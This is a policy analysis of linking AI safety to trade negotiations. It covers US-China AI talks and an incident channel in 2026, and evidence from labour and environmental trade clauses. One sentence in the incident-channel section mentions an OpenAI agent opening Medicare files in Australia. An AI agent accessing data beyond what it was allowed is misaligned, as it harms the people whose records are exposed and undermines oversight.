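Technology companies and some politicians in the president's own party objected. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, warned that the decision would leave a vacuum for China to fill. According to Rangel and Wallach, industry lobbyists made restoring the source-code proposal a priority, and within months press reports suggested that the White House was reviewing the whole digital trade policy.

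The talks continued without the proposal, and in February 2024 the governments leading them circulated a draft, the WTO's *Electronic Commerce Agreement* (2024), which they called "commercially meaningful and inclusive". The version they published that July, after five years of negotiation, has no source-code clause. The participating governments therefore avoided a new restriction, but the source-code clauses in the USMCA and the CPTPP remained in force.

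Other negotiators are still looking for a compromise. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Priliadi, 2025), a policy brief on Southeast Asia's digital agreement, lists algorithm oversight and conformity assessment among the circumstances in which governments require access to source code. An agreement that named both would avoid much of the argument over the USMCA's wording.

### Trade pressure since 2025

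The second Trump administration has relied more on tariff threats than on digital trade clauses. In February 2025, the president ordered officials to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The episode showed how quickly pressure over market access could change a close partner's digital policy, although the policy was a tax and not a safety rule.

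The United States has also objected to AI rules directly. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had urged European governments to reject the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, which included safety measures for the most capable models. The EU still published the final code in July. It has a much larger market than Canada, so it was better able to resist.

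These episodes support the critics' claim that trade policy can work against AI regulation, but they weaken the case for keeping AI safety out of trade agreements, because a government can threaten tariffs over a safety law whether or not an agreement mentions AI. A clause that expressly protected safety testing might give the country under pressure a better legal defence, though it probably wouldn't help against a partner willing to break the agreement.

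The USMCA is now open to revision. On 1 July 2026, the United States refused to renew it in its current form. It stays in force and will be reviewed annually until the three countries agree on an extension or it expires in 2036, according to FreightWaves' *USMCA enters uncertain future after U.S. rejects automatic renewal*. Any of them can also leave with six months' notice, as Gulf News' *The US, Canada and Mexico begin bumpy negotiations* explains. The main American demands concern trade deficits, cars and dairy products, so source code could receive little attention or be traded for a concession elsewhere.

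Public Citizen wants negotiators to delete the source-code clause, while the industry groups want to keep it. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, which follows the talks for importers and exporters, reports that CCIA's complaints in the review are about Canadian laws on streaming and online news and Mexican rules on cloud services for banks. None of these is an AI safety law. The tracker had found no published American or Mexican proposal covering the whole digital chapter, but it lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change. A letter that excluded weights from the clause would confirm the narrow reading and help safety evaluators. If the letter instead protected weights as it does source code, Canada would lose its best argument for access to them.

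## The case for negotiating AI safety alongside trade

It would be hard to move the United States and China with treaty duties or market bans. But the two governments already negotiate about trade several times a year, and supporters of the fourth view want to use those talks for AI safety. They see the negotiations, rather than the treaty, as the useful part of trade policy. Senior officials meet regularly, leaders pay attention because tariffs affect prices and jobs, and each side has something the other wants. The talks could produce a separate AI safety text, or even an informal understanding, and no trade panel would enforce either.

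At a minimum, trade talks give officials a place to discuss AI. A more ambitious approach is issue linkage, in which negotiators combine two subjects in one negotiation so they can exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other.

### How issue linkage works

Suppose country A wants each government to inspect the other's AI laboratories, while country B wants lower tariffs. The table shows how much each proposal is worth to each country, using invented values.

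| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory inspections alone | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Tariff cuts alone | −1 | +4 | A refuses |
| Inspections and tariff cuts together | +4 | +2 | Both accept |
| Hotline for AI incidents alone | +2 | +2 | Both accept |

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the logic of the third row in 1979, and the political scientist Paul Poast tested it in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012). He compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade linkage substantially increased the chance of agreement. Those governments were looking for allies, though, whereas an AI safety deal would require rivals to restrain themselves.

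*Negotiation Arithmetic* (James Sebenius, 1983) explains that adding a subject can also destroy a deal. Suppose B demands advanced chips as well, a concession worth 6 to B and −6 to A. The package is now worth −2 to A, so if B insists on the chips, A walks away from the inspections and the tariff cuts too.

The hotline is different because both countries gain from it, so neither needs a concession to accept it. If they make it part of the package and the tariff talks collapse, they lose the hotline too. Linkage is therefore most useful for cooperation that would otherwise leave one side worse off, such as verification or agreed restraint. For incident notification, and perhaps for exchanging test methods, linkage may add risk for little benefit.

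Threatening trade penalties to win concessions on other issues has a poor record. In 1993, President Clinton made the renewal of China's normal tariff rates conditional on progress on human rights. A year later he renewed them anyway, though he acknowledged that China had not made enough progress. The penalty would have hurt American exporters too, and China's leaders treated the demand as interference in how they governed.

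China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, uses three conditions from the political scientist William Norris to explain such failures. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have nowhere else to buy, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls on China met none of them. China could retaliate because it controls roughly 70 per cent of the global supply of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and companies rerouted trade through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Andrade expects an incident channel to need no outside pressure, because neither government would benefit from an AI catastrophe on the other's soil.

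Even a fair exchange can be hard to keep. A government can reverse a tariff cut within days but cannot take back a test method it has shared, so the side that shares information first takes the greater risk. A government must also be able to deliver what it offers. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that members of Congress want to legislate tough new limits on chip sales to China. Such a law would take away one of the main concessions the president can offer.

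### The EU-US Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States had earlier tried regular meetings without linking them to trade concessions. Their Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021, brought ministers together roughly every six months and had ten working groups on subjects such as technology standards and export controls, but it did not negotiate tariff cuts.

In December 2022, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council published a joint roadmap on AI. The two sides planned to agree on shared terms, cooperate on international standards and tools for trustworthy AI, and monitor existing and emerging risks. The first result was a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023, which experts revised the following year. At the council's sixth ministerial meeting, in Belgium in April 2024, the two sides announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute on ways to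 evaluate models.

The council went from a plan to a first result in about six months, which is fast for trade negotiations. But the result was only a glossary, and neither government had to change a rule or test a model. The EU went on to write its AI Act on its own, while the United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments.

The council also had no treaty behind it, so no government was in breach when the meetings stopped. The second Trump administration did not convene it in 2025 and negotiated tariffs with the EU through other channels. A committee set up by a trade agreement would at least have continued to exist, though ministers could still have stayed away.

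### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China are rivals, and their talks have included large trade concessions from the start. In October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping reached a deal in South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China's commitments included effectively ending its export controls on rare earths. The accompanying tariff truce was to last until November 2026, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

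AI became part of the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. For MacCarthy and Schonander, the turning point came on 7 April, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. After the summit, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry was less specific, confirming that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The leaders also agreed to establish a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

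The AI dialogue began four months later, as part of the trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and other Chinese officials in New York. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but did not address the proposal.

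China's Commerce Ministry soon adopted the talks as its own process. On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington for a summit with Trump, it described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that the White House announced the incident channel on 25 September and that Beijing did not immediately comment. The Commerce Ministry confirmed the channel three days later. It called the consensus on AI part of the trade round's results and said the next session would take place by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent and He, who lead the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue.

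In a 10 November speech on his goals for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

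The two governments' public accounts match on the existence of the talks more than on their content.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed | Agreed, with a first session in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for serious incidents affecting national security | Agreed, for "AI-related incidents" |
| Content of the dialogue | Common goals and threats, and an exchange of testing practices | Risks and benefits of AI |
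| Human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The military understanding is the least certain item. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published by the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Bessent first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions", and then of "major" military actions and operations. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had both affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a more limited but clearer agreement.

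### Whether the incident channel works

The emergency channel that Bessent and He discussed in September was not yet operating in mid-November, and communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, 2026, citing Reuters). Bessent had said a few days earlier that the Shenzhen talks would work out how the two sides would warn each other. The available reports up to early December give no sign that the channel has since started, or that the second session of the dialogue took place by its November deadline.

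A telephone line between two ministries is easy to set up, so the delay probably has more to do with what the governments would share over it. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for reporting one. If the channel covers only threats to national security, the incident in which an OpenAI agent opened Medicare files in Australia might not count.

The governments may also lack the information. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, argues that neither gets what it needs from its own developers. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September commits them to identify and fix safety problems but does not require them to inform regulators.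 The main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of about $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers only one.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides it among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. The Delo article suggests that the two governments use their next talks to make the channel work better, but most of the necessary changes are domestic. Washington doesn't need a concession from Beijing to require American developers to report incidents, and a channel would be of little use until it did so.

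Most of the people leading the talks are economic officials, which adds to the problem. MacCarthy and Schonander write that a 2024 AI meeting in Geneva went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into political and trade disputes. They want both sides to send senior officials together with people who understand testing. A trade delegation can supply the senior officials, but it would have to bring in the testing experts from elsewhere.

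### Tariffs and chips

The tariff talks that run beside the AI dialogue have also moved slowly. The Board of Trade is supposed to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, limited to products neither side considers sensitive. Greer said in September that the board was operational and could provide "a kind of ballast for the relationship". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports, citing China's Commerce Ministry, that the board first met about eight weeks later, by video on 13 November. It had no tariff cuts ready for Shenzhen. The delay between Greer's statement and the first meeting is a reason for caution whenever either government describes a new body, including the incident channel, as established.

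Trump and Xi extended the tariff truce by two months at their September summit, and it now expires on 10 January 2027. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor site, several Chinese measures could return that day, including export controls on rare earths, an extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods, port fees and sanctions on American companies.

Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer. According to Stanciuc, controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The United States has bargained over export controls before. In the 2025 deal, it suspended for a year a rule extending its controls to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended controls on rare earths. But Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

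On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules that further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own industry. If he is right, access to second-tier chips may already be worth less as a concession than American officials once assumed, though Bessent had an interest in playing down what the controls cost Nvidia.

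Exchanging advanced chips for safety commitments would also help China train more capable models, which would add to the danger from AI in a way that a tariff cut on soybeans does not. The United States would need to be confident that China would keep its commitments, and it has no inspectors to check. It would also give up part of the leverage over chip supplies that a certification scheme like the IAIO would depend on.

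This is one reason specialists who disagree about the aims of the AI dialogue agree that it should exclude chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries, but still favours talks "narrowly focused on AI safety issues". MacCarthy and Schonander go further and reject any exchange of concessions, such as better chips in return for Chinese limits on open-source models, which anyone can download. They think China would see pressure over these models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government shares its methods and adopts precautions for its own reasons.

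Parallel action suits the exchange of testing methods, where both sides can learn without giving anything up. It is less convincing as a way to secure restraint, because a government that would limit a dangerous model only if its rival did the same needs a commitment from the rival, not just a description of the rival's policy.

### Did the trade talks help or endanger the AI dialogue?

Supporters of joint negotiation can point to how the dialogue began. The 2024 Geneva talks had stalled, and two years later a trade round produced a first AI session, agreement on an incident channel and a date for another meeting. The trade consultations were already in their eighth round, so nobody had to create a new forum or decide which officials should lead it. Trump and Xi also planned four meetings in 2026, which gave their officials a series of deadlines. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group,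 told Ng that easier subjects such as farm trade could help build mutual trust.

However, the trade talks may have served more as a shared venue than as a means of issue linkage. Just before the Beijing summit, Anthropic's announcement about Mythos gave both governments a new reason to worry about cyber attacks, and they might have opened a dialogue even without a tariff dispute. Biden and Xi agreed on their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons without a comparable trade package. The governments announced tariff cuts, coal purchases and the incident channel together in September, but there is no public evidence that either made a concession on one to obtain another.

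On the opposite reading, the arrangement leaves AI safety exposed to every tariff or chip dispute. If either government broke off the trade consultations, it would also suspend the mechanism under which Bessent and He discuss AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal threaten the improvement in relations. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the two countries had to manage their differences over the chip rules to prevent further deterioration.

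So far the dialogue has continued. Xi met Trump three days after the chip restrictions and still called for cooperation on AI safety. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This is weak evidence against the view that AI safety talks are hostage to trade disputes, because promising to keep talking is easy. A better test would be whether China kept reporting incidents during a tariff war, but there is no working channel for reporting them.

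In the weeks after Shenzhen, the Trump administration was preparing new tariffs on China, the EU and more than 12 other economies, according to reports relayed by *الصراع الصيني الأمريكي ينتقل إلى شعار التوازن*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. China's Foreign Ministry called the plan a political manoeuvre. But the expected tariffs would stay within the limits of the truce, and China extended its suspension of export restrictions on some critical minerals. On 30 November, China announced export controls on certain walking robots and their software, starting on 29 December. The German investor site, citing Reuters, reports that restrictions on selected AI products are expected to follow.

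Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, with trade, AI regulation and Taiwan reportedly on the agenda. Bessent has been cautious about the prospects. Former Chinese vice finance minister Zhu Guangyao expects the trade negotiators to resume work in January, around the time the truce ends, according to World Journal's *中前首席談判代表：中美1月貿易會談 將開啟新篇章*. A collapse is therefore not the most likely outcome, but officials could easily neglect the AI dialogue for months while they deal with tariffs.

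Negotiating AI safety separately from trade would not remove this danger. China suspended climate and military talks with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Military talks can also move slowly even when they have no link to tariffs. A memorandum on preventing accidents between the two armed forces, which Beijing announced after the September summit, was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

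The trade talks probably made the AI dialogue happen sooner, and they have not yet damaged it. It would make sense to use the talks to launch cooperation and then let the most basic parts run independently of them. Technical staff could operate the incident channel under a standing instruction to keep it open whatever happens to tariffs. Bessent and He could still handle disagreements that need political authority.

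### The refusal to slow down

More trade concessions would not produce an agreement on restraint if neither government wanted one. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, he put the American lead over China at a year to a year and a half and said that a country in the lead should not open up to its rival. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he conceded that it had "some bad elements", and he opposed any rules that would control or stifle it.

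These remarks only partly conflict with Bessent's call for more transparency between the two leading AI powers, because a government can warn a rival about a runaway AI agent without sharing its best models. But if Trump values the American lead as highly as he says, he is unlikely to agree to a pause in exchange for any tariff cut. His view also gives American officials a reason to withhold details of safety tests that might help Chinese developers catch up.

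China's position is less clear. Xi speaks of human control and guarding against safety risks, and the Delo article reports that Chinese officials have visited developers to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Yet when American technology leaders called for slower development, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". Chinese officials may suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. They might accept rules that let China catch up first, but Trump has ruled out such terms.

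Of the five tasks of AI safety cooperation, incident notification and limited exchanges on testing are now within reach because both governments have said they want them or something close to them. Common standards would need more trust and technical work. Linking AI safety to trade would help most with verification and restraint, but neither is under discussion.

### The San Francisco Declaration

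Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US State Department announced a very different agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains and reduce dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence to apply pressure.

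According to VOA, the declaration sets out a shared security framework for sensitive technology and for critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. The governments will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, including software, materials and components. In the text released by the State Department, they also call for coordinated action against economic coercion and market-distorting policies.

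None of the provisions VOA quotes or describes requires governments to test models, report AI incidents or limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration may mention model safety elsewhere, but that would fall outside its two main areas. Measures against theft could still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, since criminals who stole a frontier model could remove its safeguards. But these measures would not address a model that its developer had failed to make safe.

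When asked about the declaration, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. The United States was negotiating an incident channel with China in the same week that it organised partners to protect their technology from rivals, most obviously China. The two policies are compatible if the channel carries only warnings. They would be harder to combine if the United States wanted China to open its laboratories to inspection while US partners tightened controls on what China could buy.

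The declaration is also a missed opportunity among countries that already trust one another. Six of the ten signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes. Their model testers already work together, and a new agreement links their governments on chips, materials and infrastructure. A commitment to test frontier models jointly would have been much easier to negotiate in that group than in the talks with China, and the United States would not have had to offer tariff cuts to get it.

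## Whether labour and environmental chapters changed what governments do

Countries that already trust one another, such as those behind the San Francisco Declaration, could probably agree on AI safety duties fairly easily. But the duties would achieve little if governments signed them and carried on as before. The best evidence on whether such duties change what governments do comes from labour and environmental chapters, which negotiators have added to trade agreements since the 1990s.

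*The Evolution of Labour Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, by Marceau, Walker and Oeschger, examined 512 agreements that took effect between 1990 and 2022. Agreements with a partner in Europe or the Americas increasingly include binding labour commitments and dispute procedures. African and Asia-Pacific countries remain cautious about tying market access to labour standards in agreements with each other. This caution could be a problem for AI safety duties, because Asia-Pacific economies have signed most of the agreements with AI clauses.

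### Forest protection

The most careful study concerns deforestation, which often increases after a trade agreement because farmers clear land to grow more crops. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, 2021) tested whether the increase was smaller when the agreement required governments to protect forests or biodiversity. It measured forest loss from satellite data covering 193 countries between 2001 and 2014.

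Negotiators tend to include forest clauses where forests are already at risk, so simply comparing agreements with and without such clauses would be misleading. In the full sample, the clauses were associated with about 7 per cent more forest loss. Abman and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each agreement was to have a forest clause from characteristics such as its members' location, forest cover and biodiversity. They then compared 35 agreements that had a clause with 10 similar agreements that did not.

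Annual forest loss rose by about 23 per cent after agreements without the clauses, and the clauses offset the whole increase. The journal version, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024), is slightly more cautious, describing the increase as "almost entirely" offset and the evidence as "plausibly causal".

The main weakness is the comparison group. It contains only ten agreements, and the method can account only for differences that the researchers could observe. A government that cared more about its forests might accept a clause but also protect its forests regardless of it. One agreement, between South Korea and a group of Southeast Asian countries with severe deforestation, was used repeatedly as a match. When Abman and colleagues left it out, the estimated effect was almost the same, at 24 per cent. A second method, which followed individual countries over time, gave similar results.

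Special dispute procedures for the environmental clauses brought no detectable extra benefit. Abman and colleagues conclude that enforceable wording and a general dispute procedure are enough. But every agreement in the sample had a general dispute procedure, so the study can't show how well the clauses would have worked without one. It also grouped very different clauses together. The agreement between the United States and Peru has a detailed annex whose requirements include an office with enough staff to investigate violations of forest law, while other agreements merely promote sustainable forestry.

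The result is encouraging for AI safety duties because it concerns actual forest loss and not just new laws. However, satellite images show forest loss, while no comparable public record would show whether a developer had skipped a safety test. A government could therefore more easily neglect an AI duty without its partners noticing.

### Reform before signing

Human rights researchers disagree about whether trade agreements change governments or whether governments that are already changing sign them. In *Trading Human Rights*, Hafner-Burton (2005) distinguished hard standards, under which a government can lose trade benefits for violating human rights, from soft standards, under which it cannot. Using data on 177 countries from 1972 to 2002, she found that agreements with hard standards often reduced repression. Agreements with soft standards did not systematically reduce it, and neither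 did human rights treaties. Most existing AI clauses would count as soft standards.

This study's weakness is selection bias, because governments that expect to comply with an agreement are more likely to sign it. In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) used data on agreements from 1976 to 2009 and compared similar countries to correct for this. They concluded that the agreements were unlikely to affect human rights.

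The timing of reforms could explain part of the disagreement. *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (Kim 2012) found that countries tended to improve labour rights before signing trade agreements with the United States. If so, a study that looks only for changes after signing could miss reforms that the prospect of an agreement caused. However, the United States may have chosen partners that were improving labour rights anyway.

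Mauritania's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a country is offered trade preferences because of its human rights reforms or for other reasons. According to ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?*, its government set up a human rights commission to address slavery before President Clinton announced in 1999 that he intended to grant the country American tariff preferences. But the government had also recognised Israel and cut diplomatic ties with Iraq, both of which would have pleased Washington.

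### The complaint against Guatemala

The first labour case that the United States took to a panel under a trade agreement lasted nine years. In April 2008, the American union federation AFL-CIO and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained to the US Department of Labor that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, required Guatemala to enforce them.

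Most of the delay occurred before the panel began to hear the case, as USTR's *Guatemala Submission under CAFTA-DR* shows. The United States asked for consultations in July 2010 and for a panel in August 2011. The two governments then suspended the case while they negotiated an 18-point plan, which they signed in April 2013. The plan committed Guatemala to strengthening inspections and the enforcement of court orders within six months. Guatemala took only some of the steps, and the United States resumed the case in September 2014.

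The panel ruled against the United States in June 2017, even though it found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its law by not securing compliance with court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces (CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel, *In the Matter of Guatemala*, 2017). The agreement prohibited such failures only if they were prolonged or repeated and occurred "in a manner affecting trade".

The United States argued that any failure that reduced an exporter's labour costs affected trade. The panel rejected this argument because it would have made the trade condition almost meaningless. The panel instead required proof that the failure had given an employer engaged in trade "some competitive advantage". The United States had to show that the effect was more than brief or trivial, but it did not have to calculate the advantage or produce company accounts.

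Only one workplace met this test. In November 2006, the clothing manufacturer Avandia dismissed all nine leaders of a new union. A court ordered the company to reinstate them eight days later, but after nine months only two had returned, both to lesser jobs. The panel inferred that Avandia had gained an advantage because its workers could no longer organise effectively.

At Fribo, another clothing manufacturer, 15 dismissed workers had returned within about three months, and the panel wanted evidence that the delay had weakened the union. The United States had not proved that the rubber producer Solesa exported to other members of the agreement.

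The case failed because the United States had to show that the same conduct was sustained or recurring and that it affected trade. The eight workplaces together might have shown a recurring failure, but the United States had not proved that this wider pattern affected trade. The failure at Avandia did affect trade, but the panel did not consider it sustained or recurring.

Labour advocates blamed the panellists. ILRF, an American labour rights group, complained in *Labor Experts Censure "Wrong Turn" in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* that two of the three were trade lawyers with no labour expertise. Inside U.S. Trade reported that USTR also thought the panel had "incorrectly concluded" that the failures did not affect trade. But the evidence was also thin, as the United States submitted no statement from a worker or organiser about how the dismissals had affected union activity at the clothing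 manufacturers. The panel said such statements could have helped.

The wording would work poorly for AI safety. A single failure to test a dangerous model could matter more than a pattern of minor failures, even if it gave the developer no trade advantage. The USMCA's presumption of an effect on trade would make such a case easier to prove.

### The panel on South Korea

A panel under the EU's agreement with South Korea did not require an effect on trade. IISD's *The "trade-related" conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021) explains that the two governments had committed to "respecting, promoting and realising" fundamental labour rights, in line with their obligations as members of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The EU complained that Korean law restricted the right to form and join unions, and that Korea had done too little to ratify the ILO's main conventions.

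Korea replied that the EU had to show a connection with trade. The panel disagreed, because the commitment concerned labour rights in general. In January 2021, 18 months after the EU requested a panel, the panel found that parts of Korea's labour law breached the agreement. It found no breach on ratification, but said that Korea should swiftly continue the process of ratifying four conventions, according to EU Reporter's *Panel of experts confirms the Republic of Korea is in breach*.

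The EU could not impose trade penalties if Korea ignored the ruling. *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*, by the American law firm Steptoe, calls this a drawback compared with American agreements. Korea nevertheless ratified three of the conventions. Its president at the time, Moon Jae-in, had promised ratification before the EU requested the panel, so the dispute may mainly have helped him overcome opposition at home. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute*, a journal article, attributes the ratifications to the case, which probably gives the case too much credit.

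The case is still useful evidence, because it involved two advanced economies and led to reform without any threat to trade. But the panel could rely on ILO commitments that Korea had accepted by joining the organisation, and decades of ILO practice had clarified what they meant. A panel asked to apply a general duty to keep frontier AI safe would have no comparable body of law.

### Rapid response in Mexico

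The USMCA has a different procedure for complaints about union rights at a single workplace. Under its rapid response mechanism, the complaining government does not have to show a pattern of failures across the country. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* describes the steps:

1. Anyone can petition the US government about a Mexican workplace that exports, or competes with traded goods or services, in a priority sector. The US government has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence to proceed.
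2. It asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish.
3. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments have 10 days to try to agree on a remedy.
4. If they disagree, a panel of labour experts can decide. The United States may then remove tariff preferences or impose penalties on goods from that workplace, and after repeated violations it can refuse the goods entry.

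The United States can put pressure on the company before any panel rules. When it requests an investigation, it can stop customs officials from finalising the duties on the workplace's goods, so importers can still bring the goods in but don't know how much they will owe. In a case against the textile producer Carolina Performance Fabrics, the United States received a petition on 10 September 2026 and took this step on 13 October, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026).

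A remedy takes longer. In the table, the petition dates for four workplaces come from Wallace (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, and those for the tyre manufacturer Corporación de Occidente come from ICPA.

| Petition | Governments announced a remedy | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | February 2026 | 15 months |
| 11 April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months |
| 12 June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 months |
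| 29 July 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| 28 October 2025 | 2 October 2026 | 11 months |

These cases all needed a formal plan, so they may not be typical. They took far longer than the treaty's timetable suggests but were much faster than the case against Guatemala.

Brookings counted 42 cases in early 2026, and ICPA lists three more from September and October, for a total of at least 45. In 11 of the 32 cases finished by August 2025, workers gained a new union, a new or revised collective agreement, or both. At a General Motors factory with 6,500 employees, workers formed an independent union and negotiated an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

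In other cases, workers won reinstatement or back pay. In October 2026, the United States closed a case against Alimentos Grole after the company reinstated nine workers, disbanded an internal committee that had favoured management and agreed to give a union access to the workplace. But VU Manufacturas, which had been close to bankruptcy before the complaint, shut its factory instead of bargaining with an independent union.

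Panels have rarely been necessary. By October 2026 they had found violations in two cases, at the call centre company Atento Servicios and at Orla Mining's Camino Rojo mine. Another panel, in the San Martín mine case, ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Most companies and governments settled before a panel was needed, which suggests that the threat of losing sales had more influence than the rulings.

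The effect on Mexico's wider workforce has been smaller. The US government estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, less than 1 per cent of Mexico's more than 5 million manufacturing workers. Some employers may have improved conditions to avoid a complaint, as Brookings thinks happened at a 3M factory, but this has not raised wages across the economy. The American Economic Liberties Project quotes Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union, as saying that the cases had not changed "the reality on the ground in any significant way".

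Mexico had also reformed its labour system before the mechanism began. American pressure during earlier trade talks, and demands from Mexican unions and the ILO, contributed to a constitutional reform in 2017. A 2019 law, passed during the USMCA process, gave workers secret votes on their unions and contracts, and created new labour courts and an independent body to register unions. Without these changes, workers who won a case would have had fewer rights to use. This fits Kim's finding that countries reform before signing, although the Mexican government elected in 2018 also wanted labour reform.

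### The 2026 review

The 2026 review of the USMCA left the rapid response mechanism unchanged. Labour was not among the main reasons the United States gave for refusing to renew the agreement on 1 July, but it became part of the formal agenda of the US-Mexico talks later that month. Greer, the US Trade Representative, told senators that labour would probably need more work in 2027. By mid-October, ICPA had found no published proposal from any of the three governments to amend the labour rules.

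Unions and other advocates want the mechanism to cover agriculture and to apply equally to American and Canadian workplaces. Mexico can currently complain about an American workplace only if the workplace is under an enforced order from the US labour board, and every case so far has concerned a workplace in Mexico. The Mexican government wants the United States to provide more evidence and to use the mechanism only as a last resort.

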